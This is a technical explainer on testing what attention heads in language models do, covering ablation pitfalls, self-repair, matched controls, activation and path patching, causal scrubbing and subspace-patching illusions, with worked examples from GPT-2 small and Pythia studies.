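Ablation removes what a head reads and what it writes at the same time, so a drop in the answer's logit doesn't show that the head promoted the answer. For example, removing the four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference, although these heads act mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend.

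One way to test what a head reads separately from what it writes is to change only its attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) gives the chosen heads equal attention weights on all available positions, so a head at the fifth token puts 0.2 on each of the first five, and leaves the OV circuit unchanged. A large effect suggests that the model depends on the head selecting particular positions, although the head now also writes an average over all available positions, which could itself do damage. The test doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses what it normally selects.

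A rise after removal is just as ambiguous. If the measure is the logit difference, the head may have suppressed the right answer or promoted the wrong one, as in the table of four cases in the discussion of DLA. If the measure is the answer's probability, the head may only have been raising the logits of unrelated words on this prompt.

Normalization can also produce a rise. Removing a head with a small positive contribution can enlarge the other contributions by more than that head added, as in the earlier example where such a head had a negative true effect.

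Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed this in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. Each Pythia layer runs its heads and MLP in parallel, so no later component could respond to the removal, and the change must have come from normalization. For another last-layer head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization factor shrank on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resample ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

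### Removing one head and only one head

An ablation can also fail because the code removes the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in an existing program and measured its effects in GPT-2 small.

The formula for a head's output gives each head its own matrix $W_O$. In the usual GPT-2 code, these matrices are parts of one large matrix. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The code joins the numbers from all the heads into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the large matrix to get the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream.

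To remove head 7, we need to set its 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication. The faulty code zeroed the same 64 positions afterwards. It ran without an error because the list has 768 entries both before and after the multiplication. But afterwards each entry can combine contributions from all 12 heads, so the code deleted one-twelfth of the whole layer's output coordinates and left most of head 7's contribution in place.

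A layer with two heads, each producing one number, shows the difference. If the heads produce $p$ and $q$, and the output matrix turns these into $(p+q,\; p-q)$, then:

- Setting $q$ to zero before the multiplication gives $(p,\; p)$, which contains nothing from the second head.
- Setting the second entry to zero afterwards gives $(p+q,\; 0)$, which still contains $q$ and has lost part of $p$.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four common English words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the two lists again shared no heads.

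Huang's code now automatically checks that the ablation zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that removing the intervention restores the original output. Without such checks, a published head ranking could be almost unrelated to the heads it names.

### Accuracy and log-probability

Huang's second finding is that accuracy can miss the damage from an ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the examples on a second task, adding two numbers up to 20. Accuracy on the addition task was already zero, so it couldn't fall further to reveal a harmful ablation. On the copying task, accuracy would show a collapse, but it would miss a large loss of confidence if the correct word still ranked first.

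Near-perfect accuracy is especially unhelpful for finding suppressors. Removing a head that suppresses the correct answer should make the model more confident in that answer, but accuracy can rise by only half a percentage point.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can rise or fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 nats on addition. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Log-probability falls if the answer's logit drops or if competing words' logits rise. It measures damage well, but the separate logits are also needed to justify a label such as "promoter of Mary".

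### Matched controls

Removing almost any component may do some harm, so an ablation needs a comparison with other heads. Huang generated 200 copying examples and used half to choose the five heads whose removal did the most damage. Huang then removed each of these heads separately on the other half and averaged the five effects.

The two control groups each contained 1,000 random sets of five heads. Sets in the first group came from the whole model. Sets in the second had the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five, but none of those five heads. The table gives the drop in log-probability on the held-out examples.

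| Heads removed, one at a time | Mean loss (nats) | Middle 90% of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A loss of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. None of the random sets of heads from the whole model did as much damage, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws. The result was equally strong when the random sets came from the same layers.

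This comparison shows that the five heads' effects are real and repeatable, but it is a weak test of what the heads do. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the five heads whose removal did the most damage in one half were bound to do more damage than random heads in the other.

Huang then asked whether the damage was specific to copying. In GPT-2 small, removing the chosen heads did 0.139 nats more damage to copying than to addition. For random sets of heads, the difference averaged 0.011 nats and was at least 0.139 in 7.8% of comparisons (p = 0.078). In a larger run planned in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274, so the evidence for specificity weakened. In DistilGPT2, the difference was much larger, at 0.492 nats compared with 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001).

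The subtraction implies that removing the five heads also worsened performance on addition, which the model never gets right, by about 0.27 nats. This looks like general disruption. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to almost everything that follows. The list also doesn't include L5H5 or L6H9, the two heads that Wang and colleagues classed as induction heads.

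Huang ranks evidence on five levels: correlation, information that a probe can decode, an effect of an intervention, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. Huang places the study's evidence on the third level and doesn't claim that the five heads compute induction. The claim for GPT-2 small didn't reach the fourth level because the specificity test failed. The study used only zero ablation, so some of the damage could come from giving later layers an input unlike anything in training.

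*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives a clearer example of an effect specific to particular heads. It trained a small model on stories in which a secret code sometimes appears and the model must later repeat it. Removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer did not change it. The paper's method also removes every head in the affected layers to show how much damage is possible. If removing four heads does nearly as much damage as removing all the heads in the layer, those four account for most of what the layer's heads do for the task.

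### How self-repair hides a head's effect

The simple predictions for ablation assume that the other components stay the same. In practice, later components read the altered residual stream and may change their own outputs so as to offset the loss, which is self-repair. Suppose three heads contribute to the logit of "Mary":

| Head | Intact model | Promoter removed, others fixed | Promoter removed, others respond |
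|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | +1.5 | −1.5 | +0.8 |

If the other two heads' outputs stayed the same, removing the promoter would lower the total by 3. Because their outputs change, the total falls by only 0.7. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect, which here is −0.7 − (−3) = 2.3. The suppressor's weaker output accounts for 1.3 of this, and the backup head accounts for 1.

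If we had removed only the suppressor and no later head had responded, the logit would have risen by 1.5. Ranking heads by the size of their ablation effects would therefore put the suppressor well above the promoter, although the promoter's direct contribution is twice as large.

### From backup name movers to self-repair in general

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once. The logit difference between Mary and John fell by only 5%. With the name movers removed, they searched again for heads that directly affected the logits, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Only four closely resembled the original name movers.

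One suggested cause of self-repair is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so might reward a model for having spare components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention layers with outputs from other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers warn that a component may be important even if removing it has a small effect.

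Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They used a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B and other models of different sizes. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, self-repair more than made up for the head's lost contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They estimate very roughly that normalization alone can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. MLP neurons that stop erasing the head's output account for some of the rest.

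"Backup" may not be a good name for the heads that respond. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names while the ordinary name movers are intact. In the sentences about Mary and John, they also begin to move names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both findings suggest that these heads have much the same function as the name movers but usually act later, after an earlier head has moved the name. If so, "backup" describes when a head acts on one task rather than a separate mechanism.

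### Measuring the response

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied heads that retrieve the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They divided the total repair after removing these heads into three parts: the weakening of copy-suppression heads such as L10H7, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and normalization. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the three parts contributed 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 logits.

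Gupta and colleagues also tested what happens without the response. In six Pythia models, they removed retrieval heads with a combined direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then repeated the experiment while holding the outputs of selected later heads at their values in the intact model. The table shows the resulting fall in the logit difference, averaged over 2,000 prompts. A negative number means the correct name's lead grew.

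| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall with normal responses | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing heads that promote the correct name slightly increased that name's lead. An experimenter who relied on the sign of this change would have mislabeled the heads as suppressors. When both groups of later heads were held fixed, removing the promoting heads lowered the lead in every model, as expected from their direct contributions.

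The three larger models repaired less of the damage. In the 12B model, the net response from the other attention heads was only 0.07 logits, yet holding selected backup heads fixed increased the damage by about 0.30. Individual heads can therefore respond even when the net response is small. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel, but they haven't tested this. All their results come from one type of sentence, so the trend with size may not hold for other tasks.

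Self-repair can also occur when a head is damaged but not completely removed. In the 410M model, Gupta and colleagues deliberately rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads crudely. The heads' direct contributions fell by 1.70 logits in total, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Backup heads may respond all the time

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components respond in proportion to the signal from earlier ones, whether or not anyone has removed a component. An ablation produces a particularly large change in that signal. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that a spare component switches on when another one fails.

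To test this in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. They described its strength with a number $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither name, and −1 when it favours the wrong name as strongly as it normally favours the right one. They then fitted each later head's contribution to the correct answer with a straight line:

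$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how the head responds to the name movers, and "own" is its contribution when their signal is neutral. In the invented example with three heads, the backup head contributes 0 when $\lambda = 1$ and +1 when $\lambda = 0$, so its slope is −1. At half strength ($\lambda = 0.5$), the straight line predicts a contribution of +0.5, whereas a head that switched on only after the promoter had disappeared would still contribute 0.

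Of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the line and had a slope reliably different from zero. All seven slopes were negative, so these heads contributed more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakened. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The lines also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit.

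These results support a gradual response more than an abrupt one. They are weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because the test points lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict well. In the paper's main experiments, which use true and false statements in four larger models, fitted curves predicted such points better than straight lines did.

Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative slopes "counterweights" and say that they already oppose the earlier signal in the intact model. A counterweight doesn't necessarily suppress the answer, because the label describes how a head's contribution changes rather than the sign of that contribution on a given prompt. The backup head in the example has a negative slope but contributes nothing in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues list L10H0 as a counterweight, although Wang and colleagues classed it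 as a name mover because it promotes the correct name.

On the same scale, mean ablation, which replaces the name movers' outputs with their means, put $\lambda$ close to 0 on average, as intended. But for L9H6, it put $\lambda$ outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the prompt pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. On those pairs, mean ablation gave the model an exaggerated signal for one of the names instead of removing the signal.

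### What a drop, a rise or no change supports

If removing a head lowers the answer's logit more than removing matched heads does, the model depends on that head's output for these prompts, at least under the chosen type of ablation. If the effect is also larger than on control tasks, general disruption is a less likely explanation. Neither result shows that the head promotes the answer directly. Showing that requires evidence that the head's own output raises the answer's logit and that the increase comes from the position named in the label.

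If the measure rises when a head is removed, that head is a candidate suppressor. The case is much stronger if the head's output lowers the right answer's logit when the logits are examined separately, and if the rise persists with normalization fixed and later heads held at their original outputs. Without these checks, the experiment shows only that the model does better on this measure without the head.

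Finding no change after removing a head is the weakest result, because the head may do nothing relevant, other heads may have offset its removal, or several heads may do the same job in the intact model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in Pythia-14M that attend to words that clarify the meaning of an ambiguous word. Early in training, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either alone, so testing them one at a time would have underestimated their combined effect. By the end of training, removing one of them had nearly the same effect as removing both.

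Removing a few heads together may not be enough either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used mean ablation on the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each of several models. This removed 63.7% of the gain on the induction task in the most affected model, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The paper describes the larger models as extreme cases of compensation. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and other heads may already have been producing most of the gain. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much the five heads contributed before removal and how the others changed afterwards.

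Matched controls are harder to find for larger groups. In Pythia-2.8B, the paper identified a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing it destroyed 97.1% of the gain. Removing a control group of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed only 2.9%. But the identified group included more than half the heads in 17 layers, so no non-overlapping control could match it layer by layer. The closest match shared 222 heads with the group, and removing it destroyed 90.5%. The experiment shows that the gain depends on something in the group, but it can't support a label for any single head.

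## Evidence from patching: swapping activations between prompts

Ablation shows what happens when a head's output is missing, but not which information in that output the model was using. Activation patching replaces the output with one that the same head produced on a different prompt. If the two prompts differ only in which name occurs twice, any change in the prediction comes from how the head's output depends on that difference.

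### One patch, step by step

Take the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt. Changing one word gives a second prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Researchers usually call the second prompt corrupted, although here it is just as good a sentence with the opposite answer. To patch the name mover L9H9:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output. Suppose the logit difference, Mary minus John, is +3.5.
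2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the same outputs. Suppose the logit difference is now −3.5.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but when the model reaches L9H9 at the last position, replace the head's output with the one saved from the corrupted prompt.
4. Let the later layers run normally and record the logit difference.

On the clean prompt L9H9 promotes "Mary", and on the corrupted prompt it promotes "John". Patching L9H9 should therefore lower the logit difference, perhaps to +1. Patching L10H7 should raise it, because that head would now lower the logit of "John" instead of "Mary".

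We can also patch in the other direction by running the corrupted prompt, inserting L9H9's clean output, and measuring how far the logit difference rises from −3.5.

Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the model can do without a head's normal output, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether that output is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results for the same head. If two heads carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, corrupting one head in the clean run changes nothing, but inserting one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and inserting only one clean output doesn't restore it.

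### Choosing the second prompt

Like resample ablation, patching replaces a head's output with one that the head produces on another prompt. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that zero and mean ablation put the model in unfamiliar states, so the heads that then seem important may be compensating for the damage. Patching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because combining L9H9's output from one prompt with everything else from another also puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

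The result depends heavily on the second prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name.

Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, the same kind they used for their mean ablations. In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", for example, no name is repeated, whereas the one-word change above switches which name is repeated. A head that signals only that some name occurs twice would write the same thing for both Mary-and-John prompts, so patching between them would not reveal it, but patching from the three-name prompt would.

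### Path patching

Activation patching lets the new output affect everything that comes later. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for their study of GPT-2 small, limits the change to one route. To test whether L8H6 affects the query of L9H9 at the end of the sentence, the steps are:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Start another run on the clean prompt. Give L8H6 its output from the other prompt, and hold every other head's output at its clean value.
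3. In this run, record the query vector that L9H9 would now compute.
4. Run the clean prompt one last time with nothing changed except L9H9's query, which is set to the recorded vector.
5. Let everything after that query respond normally, and record the logit difference.

Any change in the result must have travelled from L8H6 to the query of L9H9 without passing through another head. Path patching can also target a key, a value or the final residual stream. Targeting the final residual stream measures a head's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues first separated the name movers from L10H7 and L11H10 this way.

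"Direct" has a slightly different meaning in path patching than in DLA. Path patching holds the other heads fixed but recomputes the MLPs, so it includes a head's effect through later MLPs, which DLA leaves out. The two methods can give opposite signs for a head's effect if a later MLP reverses what the head wrote.

### Separating reading from writing

Swapping a head's whole output changes both where the head reads and what it finds there. To separate the two, write $a_j$ and $v_j$ for the head's attention weight and value vector at position $j$ on the clean prompt, and $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ for the same quantities on the other prompt. The experimenter can then replace the head's output with either of two mixtures:

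$$\text{attention fixed, values swapped: } \sum_j a_j W_O v'_j \qquad\quad \text{values fixed, attention swapped: } \sum_j a'_j W_O v_j$$

The effects of the two swaps may not add up to the effect of swapping the whole output. At positions where both the weights and the values differ, swapping the whole output also adds the term $(a'_j - a_j)\,W_O(v'_j - v_j)$.

The table applies these tests to three invented heads. The promoter puts 0.6 of its attention on the name that occurs once and raises that name's logit by 5 per unit of attention. The suppressor puts 0.5 of its attention on the same name and lowers its logit by 3 per unit. The steering head always attends to the name in the second clause and affects the logits only by signaling to later heads which name to avoid. The "reversed" prompt is the one where Mary gives the drink. The "new names" prompt is "When Anna and Tom went to the store,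 Tom gave a drink to". Each number in the table is the change in the Mary-minus-John logit difference, assuming no other head compensates.

| Head | Reversed, attention swapped | Reversed, values swapped | New names, attention swapped | New names, values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | −6 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Suppressor | +3 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Steering head | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

With the reversed prompt, the promoter and suppressor respond only to the attention swap. Both prompts have the same first clause, and later words can't affect a transformer's activations at earlier positions, so the values at the first "Mary" and "John" are identical. The prompt with new names keeps them in the same order, so the heads attend to the same positions and only the value swap has an effect. A zero in one column therefore doesn't show that the corresponding half of the head is irrelevant to the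 task, because that half may be the same in both prompts.

The promoter and the steering head both give negative numbers, so the sign doesn't distinguish them, but holding the later heads at their clean outputs does. The promoter's −6 then stays the same, because that head writes directly to the logits, while the steering head's −4 becomes 0.

### What S-inhibition heads inhibit

Wang and colleagues looked for the earlier heads that control the name movers in GPT-2 small and found L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. They call these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

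An earlier head can influence a later one through its queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the name movers' queries because the values seemed to do little more than copy tokens, and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to carry much information about who is giving the drink. Path patching from the four heads to those queries substantially lowered the logit difference. Patching all four paths together made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

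"Inhibition" in this label therefore means reducing the name movers' attention to "John". The logit of "John" falls because the name movers copy "John" less. The label doesn't imply that the four heads lower this logit directly, so checking whether their OV circuits suppress names wouldn't test the label.

Wang and colleagues also studied how the four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The heads could pass on the name (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). To separate these, the researchers built sentences in which one signal was reversed or random while the other stayed the same, then patched the four heads' outputs from those sentences into runs on the original sentences. The table gives the logit differences.

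| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference in these results is about $2.31P + 0.99T$, where $P$ is +1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is +1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed token signal. The mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. When both signals are reversed, the logit difference favors "John" almost as strongly as it originally favored "Mary", because the name movers now attend to "John" and copy it.

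The position signal comes from earlier heads that attend from the second "John" to the first "John" or to the word after it. Patching in those heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop.

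Two of these earlier heads, L0H1 and L3H0, appear to affect the logit difference in opposite directions depending on whether their output reaches the S-inhibition heads through the values or the keys. Whether a head that acts through other heads helps or hurts may therefore depend on the route its output takes.

### Nearly the same name for a different role

Haider and colleagues use a very similar term, "S-Inhibitor", for heads in Llama-3.2-1B. Their method gives each component a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and replaces its output with $m$ times the clean output plus $1-m$ times the corrupted one. Training pushes as many masks as possible to zero while preserving the model's performance, and the components that keep their clean outputs form the circuit. The circuit contained 58 of the model's 512 heads.

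They then labeled the surviving heads by their attention and DLA. An S-Inhibitor is a head that attends to the repeated name and has negative DLA, which Haider and colleagues take to mean that it suppresses that name's logit. Wang and colleagues' label instead describes an effect on later heads' attention. One of Haider and colleagues' examples, L15H8, is in the model's last layer, so it can't change any later head's queries.

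The sign of the scores is also a problem. Haider and colleagues define their DLA score as the effect on the correct name minus the effect on the repeated name. As in the table of four cases for DLA, a negative score for a head that reads "John" suggests that it promotes "John". The heads they call "S-Promoters" read the repeated name and have positive scores, so they are more likely to be suppressors. The two labels appear to be the wrong way round, unless the plotted scores use a different sign convention from the stated one.

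Even the attention patterns are uncertain for some heads. One passage of the paper lists L15H6 and L15H13 as attending to the repeated name, and another lists them as attending to the correct name. The pruning is reasonable evidence that the surviving heads matter as a set, but I wouldn't rely on the claimed match with GPT-2's S-inhibition heads. Measuring the two names' logits separately would settle the sign of the heads' effect, and path patching to later queries would show whether any earlier head in Llama steers later heads' attention as Wang and colleagues described.

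### When patching and ablation disagree

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) present a software framework for interpretability experiments and test it by repeating part of the GPT-2 small study. For each head in turn, they replace its output at the end of the sentence with its output from a corrupted prompt and hold all other heads at their clean values.

Patching recovered the signs of all five heads. Patching the three name movers, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, caused the three largest falls in the logit difference, and patching L10H7 and L11H10 caused the two largest rises. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues mean-ablated the three name movers together, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520.

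Both results can be true because the experiments measure different things. The patching sweep holds other heads fixed but not later MLPs, so it estimates one head's contribution plus any effect of those MLPs responding to it. The ablation also lets later heads respond, and self-repair could offset most of the loss, as it did when Wang and colleagues removed the same three heads.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude only that the ablation fails to show that the model needs the name movers. It doesn't show that these heads do nothing, and the 1% rise in the logit difference is too small to show that they are suppressors. Self-repair may explain the clash, but the paper doesn't report how the other heads changed. The average outputs might also have retained some useful information. Repeating the ablation with the later heads held at their clean outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did in the Pythia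 models, would show whether self-repair accounts for the clash.

The same study partly supports the S-inhibition label. Patching through the S-inhibition heads to the query of L9H9 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, and patching to the query of L10H0 lowered it by 22.8%. But for L9H6, the patch raised the logit difference by 4.9%. Patching the name movers' values instead had no measurable effect. Wang and colleagues reported the effect on all the name movers' queries together, which could have hidden an exception like L9H6.

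The sign of a head's effect also matters when researchers use patching to choose a whole circuit. Mueller and colleagues separate two goals that earlier work often mixed. One of their scores rewards methods for finding components that improve performance, so it gives little reason to include L10H7. The other rewards methods for finding components that together reproduce the model's behaviour, including those that make it worse at the task. A head may therefore be missing from a circuit only because the researchers were looking for components that improve performance.

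### Token and concept induction heads

Patching can also separate heads that share a name into different types. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copy text. They distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

Feucht and colleagues test for concept heads using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". The model can predict "ax" by copying. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens in the first half, so the model has nothing to copy. They take a head's clean output at the last random token, just before the final "w", and patch it into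 the corrupted run. The head's concept copying score is the average increase in the probability of "ax" that this patch causes.

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the token immediately after the patched position. A head can raise that token's logit directly, but the model predicts "ax" one position later, and the patched output can affect that prediction only if a head in a later layer reads it. The concept score therefore measures an indirect effect, and a head in the last layer must score zero on it. This may partly explain why concept heads appeared mostly in early to middle layers, while token heads were more likely to appear late.

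The two rankings had little overlap. As a control, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest for real words, so the concept heads don't seem to copy arbitrary strings several tokens at a time.

Attention patterns only partly matched the causal scores. In Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token to be copied, and the concept copying score at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. Both attention measures weight each position by the length of its value vector. Some heads have both patterns. For example, L11H2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends quite strongly to the ends of words.

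Ablation gave the clearest evidence for two separate roles. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Removing the top concept heads from Llama-2-7b damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. Removing the top token heads did the reverse. General disruption would have harmed both kinds of task in both experiments. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence exactly, it paraphrased instead.

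The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b when the token heads were removed, and it was generally weaker for single-token words. For these words, the next token and the next concept are the same, so either type of head may be able to help.

### Testing a whole description of induction heads

Causal scrubbing uses patching to test a complete account of how a component works. The experimenter states which inputs each part of the model depends on, then replaces all other activations with ones from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before.

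One such test examined two induction heads, L1H5 and L1H6, in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. It used only text positions where induction was likely to help. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on randomly chosen other texts raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213.

An induction head is usually described as having a query that depends only on the current token, a key that depends only on what a previous-token head wrote, and a value that depends only on the token the head attends to. The table shows how much of the 0.053 gap in loss each version of this description recovered. A score of 100% means the model did as well as the intact one, and 0% means it did as badly as with the two heads' outputs replaced.

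| Description | Queries tested | Keys tested | Values tested | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual description | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three layer-0 heads as always reading the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

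The usual description accounted for only about a third of the heads' benefit. Most of the shortfall came from its account of the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, while its account of what they read and copy was mostly right. In this model, then, the name "induction head" describes what the heads write better than the standard explanation describes how they find the right position. One improvement was to let the heads match several tokens at once, so that a longer repeated phrase can attract more attention than a single repeated token.

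A description that let every input matter would score 100% and explain nothing, so the gain from 35% to 86% has to be weighed against the extra inputs that the later versions allow. The results also come from one very small model.

### Patching only part of an activation

Position signals like the one from the S-inhibition heads may occupy a single direction in the residual stream, so researchers sometimes patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $v$ is a vector of length one, and $x_{\text{clean}}$ and $x_{\text{other}}$ are the two activations, the patched activation is

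$$x_{\text{clean}} + \left(v \cdot x_{\text{other}} - v \cdot x_{\text{clean}}\right) v$$

Distributed alignment search trains $v$ to change the model's answer in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. For an input $x$, it computes three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and then adds twice the second number to the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The run on input 1 has hidden numbers $(1, 0, 1)$. Patching it from the run on input 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, changes them to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the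 output for input 5, although neither of the two numbers the patch changed normally carries the input's value to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the end of the sentence. They patched between sentences that listed Mary and John in opposite orders. In the table, a fall of 100% means the two names are tied on average, and a negative fall means the patch increased the correct name's lead.

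| Activation patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

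Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP did not. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the MLP's output also eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction doesn't show that training put the information there.

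The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Makelov and colleagues also showed that the S-inhibition heads write to it and that it closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. They present this case as an example of good evidence for a patched direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction can represent something real and still have a part with no effect of its own.

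They support this with the three-number network. Its third number clearly carries the signal, and patching it from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. But if we remove the part of this direction that the output weights ignore, the output is only 1.8. That is 20% of the original effect, so the direction would fail the test. The supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%, so in this network the wrong direction scores better. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

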